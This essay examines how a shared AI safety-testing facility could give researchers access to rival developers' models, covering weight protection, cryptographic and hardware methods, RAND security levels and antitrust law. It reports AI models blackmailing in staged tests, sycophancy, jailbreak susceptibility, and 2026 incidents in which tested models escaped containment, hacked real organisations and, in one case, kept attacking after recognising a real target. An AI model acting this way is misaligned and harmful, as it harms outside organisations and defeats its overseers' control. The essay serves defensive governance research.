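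Cloning through outputs, also called distillation, requires only query access. The copier collects a model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. Ho and colleagues cite Stanford's Alpaca, a small model that researchers trained in 2023 on outputs from an OpenAI model. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it costs far less than developing a model from scratch. A shared facility adds little to this danger for models already on sale, since any customer can collect their answers. It adds more for unreleased models and for versions that show their full reasoning or run without filters. Limiting the number of queries helps, because answers to 2,000 questions about deception are of little use for copying a model's general abilities.

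Participants may also learn how to build a similar model without taking a file. An evaluator may be able to work out the size of a model's internal layers from its output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But Casper and colleagues argue that know-how already spreads between companies because developers regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may leak more than auditors do.

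The reply is weaker for a shared facility, whose staff would study A's, B's and C's models side by side and might include scientists on loan from all three. A rival that picks up design knowledge there still needs chips, data and months of work to use it, so the loss is slower than theft. It is also harder to prove, because if C's next model resembles A's, A may never know whether C's loaned scientist brought the idea back or C's engineers thought of it themselves.

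### Limiting access without losing scrutiny

Ho and colleagues propose remedies that include separating sensitive information, structured access and internal review. Structured access means letting outsiders do specified things with a model through a controlled interface, without giving them a copy. A research interface might let staff request activations from certain layers, fine-tune a version that stays on the developer's servers, or run an attack that uses the model's internals and see only whether it worked. Casper and colleagues say such an interface gives "de facto white-box" access if auditors can run any white-box procedure through it but cannot copy the weights. In 2024 they considered it an unsolved problem to design one that was flexible, comprehensive and secure.

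They also describe a variant in which auditors get full access to mock versions of the model and its data. The auditors write and debug their tests on the mock versions, then submit the finished code to run on the real model. Where no interface is flexible enough, researchers could work in a secure room at the developer's premises.

Ho and colleagues thought such measures could meaningfully reduce the risk while leaving the results open to adequate scientific scrutiny. Whether they can depends on what a critic would need to see. Suppose the staff hold back 200 deceptive answers from each model, and the probe misses 10 of A's, 12 of B's and 70 of C's. The published paper gives the miss rate as a range of 5% to 35%. A reader might conclude that the method fails on some models. But the staff may have mislabelled 60 of C's answers, in which the model was mistaken rather than deceptive, and the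 probe correctly left them unflagged. C's true miss rate would then be 10 out of 140, or about 7%.

To find the error, somebody has to reread C's answers, which requires only the outputs. If a critic suspects the probe itself, a second team has to rerun the experiment on the same version of the model. Charnock and colleagues stress the value of such stable access, in which the developer keeps a version available after newer ones replace it. People outside the facility could try the published procedure on a model with public weights, but this would check only the method, not the error rates for A, B and C.

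If the facility assigns separate teams to A's, B's and C's models, the teams may come to define a lie differently without anyone noticing. The facility could instead divide the work by material. One group would label all three models' answers without seeing any activations, while a separate group handled each model's internals. Internal reviewers could then check what a report discloses, and the second team would check whether it is correct.

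These arrangements suit experiments with a fixed procedure better than exploratory work, because researchers exploring an unfamiliar model often decide what to examine next based on what they have just found. If each step needs a request and a review, they will examine less. A mock-up helps little, because it lacks whatever is strange about the real model. For exploratory work, Ho and colleagues' suggestion of using older models with fuller access may be the better compromise.

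### Is asking questions enough?

A facility would be far easier to set up if its researchers only needed to query models. Ho and colleagues thought researchers could develop tests and protocols for attacking models with query access. Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that serious audits need more. As far as the public knew then, outside auditors of the leading systems had queried them and had little other information.

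Their central argument is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss a fault that appears only in response to an unusual trigger. Queries can therefore reveal faults but cannot rule them out. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because models' explanations often do not match how they produced the answer.

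White-box methods give auditors kinds of evidence that querying does not. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Querying can produce examples of answers that look tailored or neutral. If no classifier could determine from the model's internal activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers this way. In practice, an auditor can only report that the classifiers tried so far have failed, and a better one might succeed.

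In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google may well be right about source code, since the code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned. But activations do carry such information, so the claim is not an argument against giving access to them.

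*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for querying. Queries show how the actual system behaves, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and work the same way whatever is inside the system, which would be useful to a facility that compares three different models. But the paper treats query access as the minimum for an audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

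Developers also have reasons to limit deeper access regardless of what auditors could learn from it. It could leak trade secrets, expose weaknesses that damage the company's reputation or make it legally liable, and take up the time of engineers who have to supervise it. A leak could also harm the public by helping people misuse the model, but protecting a developer from embarrassment is not a public concern. A facility should therefore be wary of a developer that cites security when it refuses a request for something harmless.

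How much access a facility needs depends on the claim it wants to test. Testers can find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon by asking it. But they need evidence from inside the model to find out whether one that passes every test is behaving well only because it has recognised the tests. The deception experiment tests a claim of this second kind. Even then, internal access does not guarantee a good answer, and Casper and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

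### What outsiders have been getting

Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators were still often limited to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added. Evaluators also had little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

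The code also asks for "appropriate" access without saying what that is. Charnock and colleagues offer three levels to fill the gap:

- The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a small update to an existing model.
- Grey-box access with substantial information might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- White-box access with comprehensive information might suit a model that represents a step-change, or a case in which the decision to release depends on the results.

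Reading activations counts as grey-box access in their scheme, so the deception experiment could begin at the middle level. It would need the highest level once the staff wanted to change the activations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, models' written reasoning or access to internals. That finding is now partly out of date, because OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to open some of this material to four outside assessors. Such contracts show that a leading developer will open much of its work to people it has chosen, under terms it has negotiated, but a laboratory it governs jointly with its competitors is harder to accept.

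Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks of deeper access with measures that other industries use, such as accounts that expire, logs of everything a visitor does, and rooms where visitors read documents under supervision. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is weak because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access, which suggests that they find shallow access worthwhile but doesn't show whether deeper access would be. The comparison with other industries is also limited, because deeper access could teach visitors how to build a competing model, a risk that banks don't face from their auditors.

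*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists outside access to models, preventing model theft and shared model governance among the field's open problems. It also notes that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, rivals Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, which is a small part of what a shared facility would do. Both published their results on 27 August. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) describes such cross-testing as one way developers can collaborate directly, and expects it to reveal blind spots that a single company would miss.

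Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public, and each company accessed the other's through the interface that any paying software developer can use. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that both companies relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. These filters screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The models kept their safety training.

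Anthropic's main tool was an AI agent, itself a version of Claude, that played a user or an organisation in long invented scenarios. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without knowing which model it was judging. Bowman and colleagues reported the following:

- They found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", although every model did something concerning in the simulations.
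- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, sometimes after a flimsy pretext and in most cases after a simple direct request.
- All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases they came to encourage beliefs that looked delusional.
- In a staged scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, o3 took it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two, so the rates are not comparable with those of the other models.

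OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a system's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. The models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to provoke made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. This limited false statements but made the models less useful, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

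Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a text-only set-up that it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had devised to find weaknesses in its own models, which may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. A facility with permanent staff could reduce such problems by learning how each member's models work best and building a set-up that favours none of them.

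The two companies also had unequal access, even at the level of querying. Bowman and colleagues could not use any test that depended on a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI's report quotes passages of reasoning from Claude Opus 4.

The exercise shows that competitors can relax filters for each other, exchange results before publication to catch misunderstandings, and publish unflattering findings. It gives no evidence about sharing unreleased models. GPT-5 was not available during testing, though OpenAI launched it before the reports came out. Neither company showed the other any weights or activations. Apart from the relaxed filters, each gave its rival little that a customer could not buy, so the risk of theft hardly rose. The deception experiment would require much more access than either company gave here.

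Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for everyone to use could be easier to expand. Publishing tests is a serious alternative to a shared laboratory when the tests work by querying a model. It does not help with tests that need a model's activations, because outsiders cannot run those on a closed model even if the tests are public.

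### Enriching uranium with closed machines

Governments have faced a similar problem with uranium enrichment. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form to separate the lighter isotope, uranium-235, from the heavier uranium-238. Fuel for most reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, and a nuclear weapon typically needs about 90%. The technology is dual-use because centrifuges can produce either level of enrichment.

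In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, and their joint enterprise became Urenco. They pooled sensitive technology under joint government oversight. Sharing gave them an enrichment industry that did not depend on the United States, but it also meant more people and firms handled the designs.

One of those people was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch engineering laboratory that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. His employer gave him centrifuge documents to translate. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan knowing the designs and which companies supplied the parts, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on that knowledge. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted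 espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of a procedural fault.

Urenco's later expansion relied on a stricter division. Its plant in New Mexico and the French company Orano's Georges Besse II plant both use centrifuges from a specialist manufacturer that Urenco and Orano jointly own. The centrifuges are supplied as an industry-termed "black box", which means the host country gets a working plant while the manufacturer keeps their design and production to itself. International inspectors can check how much uranium enters and leaves an enrichment plant, and how enriched it is, without learning how to build the centrifuges.

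Khan's case applies quite directly to AI. He had legitimate access to the material through a subcontractor, so strong defences against outsiders would not have stopped him. A shared facility would have to watch its contractors and loaned staff as well as its members. The threat of prosecution is a weak safeguard against somebody who can leave the country, and it cannot recover the information.

The black-box arrangement only partly suits AI safety research. It works for enrichment because the customer wants enriched uranium and doesn't need to understand the centrifuge. Query access to an AI model is similar, since the customer gets answers without the weights. But safety researchers often want to understand the model itself, which a closed design would prevent. They would need an arrangement between Urenco's original pooling and its later closed machines, one that lets them take particular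 measurements inside the model without being able to rebuild it.

Copying is also far easier in AI. After Khan's return, Pakistan still needed special metals, precision machinery and years of engineering to produce weapons-grade uranium. Somebody who steals a description of a model's architecture and training would likewise need chips, data and skilled people to build the model. Stolen weights are the equivalent of a finished plant, and the thief can make more of them by copying a file. Nobody can recall copied weights, whereas a developer can switch off an interface and a supplier can withhold spare parts and engineers from a centrifuge plant.

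An AI model can also lose its place at the frontier within months, whereas Iran was still running centrifuges derived from those 1970s designs some four decades later. A developer might therefore lend an older model without much commercial risk, even if it would never have lent that model when it was new. But a model that can help somebody attack a hospital's computers stays dangerous until the hospital has repaired the flaws the model can find, however many better models have come out since.

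## Sharing a model without handing it over, and keeping it contained

Researchers can measure a model's internals without being able to rebuild it if the environment where it runs limits what information they can take out. Four arrangements are meant to impose that limit: a guarded room, a protected processor, a model divided between several holders, and joint computation on disguised numbers. They differ in whom the developer must still trust and how much they slow the work.

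### A guarded room

In the simplest arrangement, which needs no cryptography, Developer A installs its model on computers that sit in a locked room and have no connection to outside networks. The facility's staff leave their phones and storage devices at the door and work at terminals that display results but cannot save them elsewhere. A supervisor watches, and the system logs every command. When the staff want to take something out, such as a table of error rates, a reviewer reads it first. At the end, Developer A erases the machines or takes them away.

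Limiting how much data leaves the room protects a model's weights well because they take up so much storage. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At two bytes each, a model of that size takes up two terabytes. If reviewers let out 10 megabytes a day, a dishonest researcher who disguised stolen weights as results would need 200,000 days, or almost 550 years, to get them all out. The limit would not protect a description of the architecture, which fits on one page and could be memorized by someone with a good memory.

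A must still trust the staff and the supervisors, and the staff must trust that A installed the model it claims to be lending. Because the model runs on ordinary hardware, it can be any size and run at full speed. The delay comes from human review. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each item and the team asks to take out thirty items a day, the review takes five hours a day.

### Trusted execution environments

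A trusted execution environment (TEE) does some of the guards' work in hardware. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. Suppose the facility owns the computers and A wants to lend its model:

1. The facility loads the program that will run the model, and the processor computes a fingerprint of that program.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The signed statement is called an attestation.
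3. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already inspected.
4. If they match, A sends the key to its encrypted weights in a form that only the protected area can read.
5. The program runs the staff's tests there and releases only the agreed results, for example the number of lies the probe missed.

The facility's administrators never see the weights. The same method can hide the staff's test questions from A, which might otherwise train its model to answer them. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and make sure the program is written correctly, because the processor will not prevent a leak if the program lets staff request any internal value.

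TEEs slow models only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that protection slowed typical queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7% and made almost no difference to the largest model tested, which had 70 billion weights. The researchers worked with Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, so they had an interest in the result. It is still plausible, because the chip computes at normal speed and loses time mainly when it encrypts data on the way in and out. A frontier model is spread over many chips, so the links between them need protection too.

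Physical access is the weak point. In October 2025, American university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD servers. An operator with these keys can forge attestations, including for Nvidia's protected chips, and trick A into sending its weights to an unprotected machine. In the example, the facility is the operator, so A would still want guards in the server room.

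Companies already run models in TEEs commercially. Using TEEs to give several parties joint control of one model is less mature. Reuel and colleagues include shared governance of models in their survey of technical tools, but warn that many of the tools they list are hypothetical and speculative.

### Splitting the model

Another way to prevent copying is to give nobody the whole model. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed dividing a neural network by its layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. Suppose A keeps the first layers of its model and the facility holds the rest. A runs a question through its layers and sends the resulting activations to the facility, which completes the answer. To train the model, the facility also calculates how the activations should change to improve the answer and sends these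 corrections back, and A uses them to adjust its layers. Neither party can run or train the model alone, and A can end the arrangement by refusing to take part.

This would suit the deception experiment, because the staff could read the activations in every layer they held. The amount of computation hardly changes, but the two parties have to exchange a lot of data. In the earlier example, each token produced 8,000 values per layer. At two bytes per value, the experiment's million tokens would send 16 gigabytes across the point where the model is divided, which an ordinary connection can carry. The delay is more of a nuisance, because a model writes one token at a time and each token needs a round trip between the parties. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, an answer of 400 tokens takes eight seconds longer.

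The protection is only as good as the missing part is hard to replace. Martic and colleagues imagined a thief who has all the training data and every weight except those in the missing part. The thief fills the gap with random weights and trains the model again. They defined the hardness of this task as

hardness = cost of retraining ÷ cost of the original training,

where both costs are for reaching the same level of performance, and the thief uses the fastest method available. A hardness near 0 means that holding back the missing part gives almost no protection, and 1 means that the thief might as well start from scratch.

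They also measured partial recovery. If an untrained network gets every answer wrong and the trained one has an error rate of 20%, then recovering 90% of the progress means reaching an error rate of 28% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100%).

Martic and colleagues erased parts of two image classifiers and three kinds of game-playing agent, then retrained them. In many settings, recovering all of the original performance took about 40% as much training as the original. At that rate, a thief would need $200 million to complete a model that had cost $500 million to train. But lower levels of performance often came back much faster, especially in ResNet50, a classifier with "skip connections" that carry information past its layers. Today's language models also have skip connections, so a thief might get a slightly worse copy quite cheaply. The 40% is also an upper limit, since somebody may find a faster way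 to retrain.

The size of the missing part made little difference. The researchers built two versions of AlexNet, the other classifier, and found them equally hard to complete even though one was about ten times as large. The position and type of the missing layer mattered more. In one of the game-playing agents, for example, early layers were harder to replace than later ones. A might therefore need to hold back only a small part of its model, provided it chose that part well.

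The game-playing agents were harder to complete than the classifiers. An agent learns from its own play, and a damaged agent plays too badly to produce useful experience. When the researchers gave one kind of agent a store of experience from before the damage, it recovered much more easily. The facility's records of conversations with A's model might help a thief in a similar way. Staff who hold the later layers also see what A's missing layers produce for every question, and they could train substitutes to imitate those outputs. Martic and colleagues mention attackers who have earlier activations but did not test this case.

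Their classifiers are also more than ten thousand times smaller than Kimi K2. AlexNet has about 60 million weights and ResNet50 about 25 million. A developer would be unwise to rely on the 40% figure for a frontier model until someone repeats the test on a large language model.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Its basic tool is secret sharing, which relies on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Modulo 101, the numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again, so 138 becomes 37.

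Suppose one of A's weights is 37. A picks a random number, 64, as the first share and calculates the second so that the two add up to 37 modulo 101. The second share is 74, because 64 + 74 = 138, which is 37 modulo 101. A gives 64 to the facility and 74 to developer B. Neither can learn anything about the weight from its share alone, because for every possible weight there is another share that would produce the right sum.

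The two holders can now multiply the hidden weight by a public input, say 5. The facility calculates 64 × 5 = 320, which is 17 modulo 101. B calculates 74 × 5 = 370, which is 67. The results add up to 84, and so does the true product, since 37 × 5 = 185, or 84 modulo 101. The holders did not have to communicate until they combined their results. (Real systems use a far larger modulus, so that a number like 185 does not wrap around.)

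It gets harder when the input is secret as well. This is the case in every layer after the first, because the values that reach it depend on A's hidden weights. Suppose the holders have the 5 only as two shares, 20 and 86. The product then includes terms such as 64 × 86, and neither holder knows both numbers. A standard solution uses random numbers that somebody has prepared in advance. The holders have shares of two random numbers, say 10 and 7, and of their product, 70. They reveal the differences 37 − 10 = 27 and 5 − 7 = −2, which give nothing away because nobody knows the 10 or the 7. The product is then

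37 × 5 = 70 + 27 × 7 + (−2) × 10 + 27 × (−2) = 185,

and each holder can calculate its share of the right-hand side alone. But they had to exchange messages to find the differences.

Non-linear steps need many more messages. Between its multiplications, a neural network performs operations such as replacing every negative number with zero. If the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for negative ones, the weight 37 is positive, but both its shares, 64 and 74, fall in the negative range. The holders therefore can't tell the hidden number's sign from their shares. If each replaced its own share with zero, the shares would add up to 0 instead of 37. The holders have to convert the number into shared binary digits and work through these in a series of small steps, many of which need another exchange. A language model also has to calculate exponentials and divisions in every layer, which takes still more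 steps.

A does not have to trust a chip manufacturer, but it must trust the holders not to combine their shares. Martic and colleagues note that some of these methods give perfect secrecy among three or more parties as long as they do not collude. Rivalry between the members may discourage collusion, although B would have an obvious motive to ask for the facility's share. The method also does not show whether A supplied its real weights.

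This takes much more computation and communication than running the model normally. In 2018 Martic and colleagues put the extra computation at more than 24 times the normal amount, with more than 16 bytes of messages for each multiplication. A model with seven billion weights does roughly seven billion multiplications per token, so at that rate each token would need 112 gigabytes of messages. Newer methods process whole tables of numbers at once and send much less. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a model of that size, at about five minutes per token. Gupta and colleagues reported in *SIGMA* (2024) that they could run a 13-billion-weight model in under a minute, after preparatory work. Kimi K2 is more than 70 times that size. At *PUMA*'s speed, generating 2,000 answers of 400 tokens would take more than seven years.

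A related method, homomorphic encryption, lets one party compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Martic and colleagues put the extra computation at more than 1,000 times the normal amount, which rules the method out for large models even if later work has reduced the overhead considerably.

Secure multi-party computation is more promising for small calculations at the end of an experiment. Suppose the staff have trained a probe on recordings that A agreed to release, and want to try it on 2,000 new ones that A wants to keep to itself. They don't want A to see the probe, because A could train its model to evade it. A can run the model normally on its own machines. For each recording, the joint calculation then needs only 8,000 multiplications and one comparison to decide whether to flag the answer. Even at the 2018 rate, the 16 million multiplications would take about 256 megabytes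 of messages.

For running the models themselves, a TEE inside a guarded room looks like the most practical choice today, because the TEE would protect against a curious administrator and the guards would prevent physical tampering with the hardware.

### How strong the defences must be

How much protection models need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels. Each level is based on a kind of attacker, and a developer reaches it if it can probably stop that kind of attacker.

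| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber unit on a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
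| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A facility that holds copies of its members' weights has to be at least as secure as its most secure member, or joining would lower that member's protection. If it holds several current frontier models, it probably needs SL5, because a state could steal the work of several companies in one operation and might spend more on the attempt. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought nobody could yet reach SL5, and that developers would need new research and help from national security agencies to get there. This is a strong reason to leave the newest weights with their developers.

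Lower security levels could be enough for other work. SL4 might suffice for older models that a rival no longer needs and that can't help anyone cause a catastrophe. If the facility holds only activations and results, the most likely thief is a staff member or a criminal group, which suggests SL3 would be enough. A set of questions about making pathogens may need more protection than SL3, even if it has little commercial value.

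### One target or many

Putting several developers' models in one building creates a very valuable target, because a thief who gets in could steal all of them. The usual reply is that one well-guarded site may be safer than many weak ones, since the members can share the high cost of guards, specialists and secure buildings.

The reply fails if the facility is added to the existing sites rather than replacing them. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of breaking into A's own data centre and a 1% chance of breaking into the facility. A keeps its original weights and lends the facility a copy. If the two risks are independent, A's chance of losing its model rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95%. However well the facility guards its copy, lending it can't make A safer than before. The chance that thieves get all three members' models in a year rises proportionally far more, from 0.05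 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one in 8,000, to about one in 100.

The reply works better when the alternative is sending models to many outsiders. If A gave copies to six testing companies, each with a 3% annual chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. A single facility with a 1% annual chance would be much safer. Pooling therefore makes more sense for models that would otherwise go to many outsiders than for models that would otherwise stay with their developers.

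When several developers rely on one facility, a mistake there affects them all at once. Guards cannot prevent this danger, and these sums leave it out.

### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026 several developers found that their models had escaped the environments meant to contain them during safety tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody had stolen anything from the developers. Most of the known cases involved one contractor, Irregular, which has offices in Israel and the United States and tests unreleased models for several frontier developers.

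| Tests | When | Organisations affected | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, with Irregular | From April; disclosed 30 July | Three | A misunderstanding left internet access open |
| Google's, with Irregular | May; confirmed 18 September | Three | The same problem at Irregular |
| Meta's, with Irregular | Disclosed in early August | One | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
| OpenAI's, with Irregular | Disclosed in early August | One website in the test described | Misconfiguration; a fictional target shared a real site's name |
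| OpenAI's internal tests | July | Hugging Face and other companies | Failures of both alignment and security |

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed its own breach on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In each case, Claude's task was to find information hidden on a fictional company's network. The instructions told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic also blamed itself and Irregular for not checking the connections beforehand and for not watching the tests closely enough.

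In the most serious case, four runs of one test obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, Claude published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems ran. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The three Claude models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but three incidents cannot establish a trend. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies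 During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test by a cybersecurity firm. One of them had the same name as the fictional company in the test, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat reported Google's statement that Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage, and that the company had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, in a statement reproduced on the software developer Willison's blog (2026). Willison noted that the model, Muse Spark, then exploited a security flaw at another company.

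Adding up the table would probably overstate the number of victims, because several models seem to have attacked the same one. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, says that different developers' models targeted one real domain whose name Irregular's engineers had unknowingly given to a fictional company. It traces the problem to a single test scenario and denies that the later disclosures are materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents came from a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised Irregular for leaving key questions unanswered, and that the company never said how many incidents there had been.

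Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's rate of one run in 23,501 is consistent with this. But a tester runs thousands of simulations before each release. If each run independently carried Anthropic's average risk, 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of producing at least one break-in. Monitoring is also difficult, because a model that is supposed to attack a simulated company looks suspicious even when it is doing its assigned task. Irregular usually had to deliver its results within 48 to 72 hours, so it cannot have had much time to read the logs.

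In these cases, one contractor's mistake exposed four competing developers, just as a mistake at a shared facility could. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular is typical of work that crosses company boundaries, where each side can assume the other has checked the network. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) noted how much top laboratories had come to trust this one start-up. But a shared contractor could also fix the fault once for everybody, and Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. Since the first known incident was in April, a facility would need to report failures to its members sooner. It also could not leave a member in Google's position to decide alone whether the others needed to know.

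Keeping tests in-house would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, because the breach began inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports an intrusion by an autonomous AI system that reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models or datasets. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI's agents also broke into other companies, compromised the data of a customer of yet another company, and were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

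OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the main driver of the breach was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to help them pass a hacking test and were not trying to harm Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security and found that the behaviour behind it had emerged more than two months earlier. Outside investigators also examined the breach.

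The two sets of failures call for different remedies. At Irregular, somebody left a connection open, and a better checklist might have prevented most of the damage. At OpenAI, the models defeated controls meant to isolate them, so a checklist would not have been enough. A shared facility would face both problems. It would run models from several developers, often unreleased and without their usual filters, and its staff would know less about each model than the people who trained it.

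### The call for isolation

On 13 October 2026, 463 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about these failures. They called for an international body and asked everyone who develops, tests or deploys models with hacking skills to "initially default to air gapping", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. An air gap separates a computer from outside networks, either physically or by technical barriers. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that the signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, see this as a short-term measure. The new body would later set standards for giving such models more access to the outside world.

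The letter puts only part of the blame on the models. It describes some of the incidents as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard. This disagreement matters less for a facility, because an air gap helps against both a careless engineer and a model that tries to get out.

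Isolation makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate how much a model could help them. Isolation wouldn't affect the deception experiment, because the staff only ask questions and record activations. A facility could therefore isolate most of its work and require a separate review for the few hacking tests that need a connection.

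An air gap is harder to reconcile with leaving the weights with the developers. If the staff in one building query A's, B's and C's models over the internet, the models are not isolated. Bringing the models to the building would make it the single target the developers wanted to avoid. The staff could instead travel to an isolated room at each company, run the same program there and take away only the error rates. The comparison would take longer, and the staff would have to persuade three companies to build such a room to the same standard.

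## Competition law and government permission

Even if A, B and C all build such rooms, courts or governments could still stop the experiment. Competition law limits what rival companies may agree to do together, and a government can forbid a developer from showing its model to foreigners. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, so American courts and officials matter most.

### How American law judges agreements between rivals

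Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition (or "antitrust") statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate it, because it has made no agreement. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

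The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases, as Felstead explains, though only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. Private plaintiffs bring most of the suits. The federal government therefore cannot guarantee that a facility won't be sued.

Safety may not count as a benefit under the rule of reason. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one of the unnamed antitrust experts doubted that agencies may offset a loss of competition with gains of another kind, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe work.

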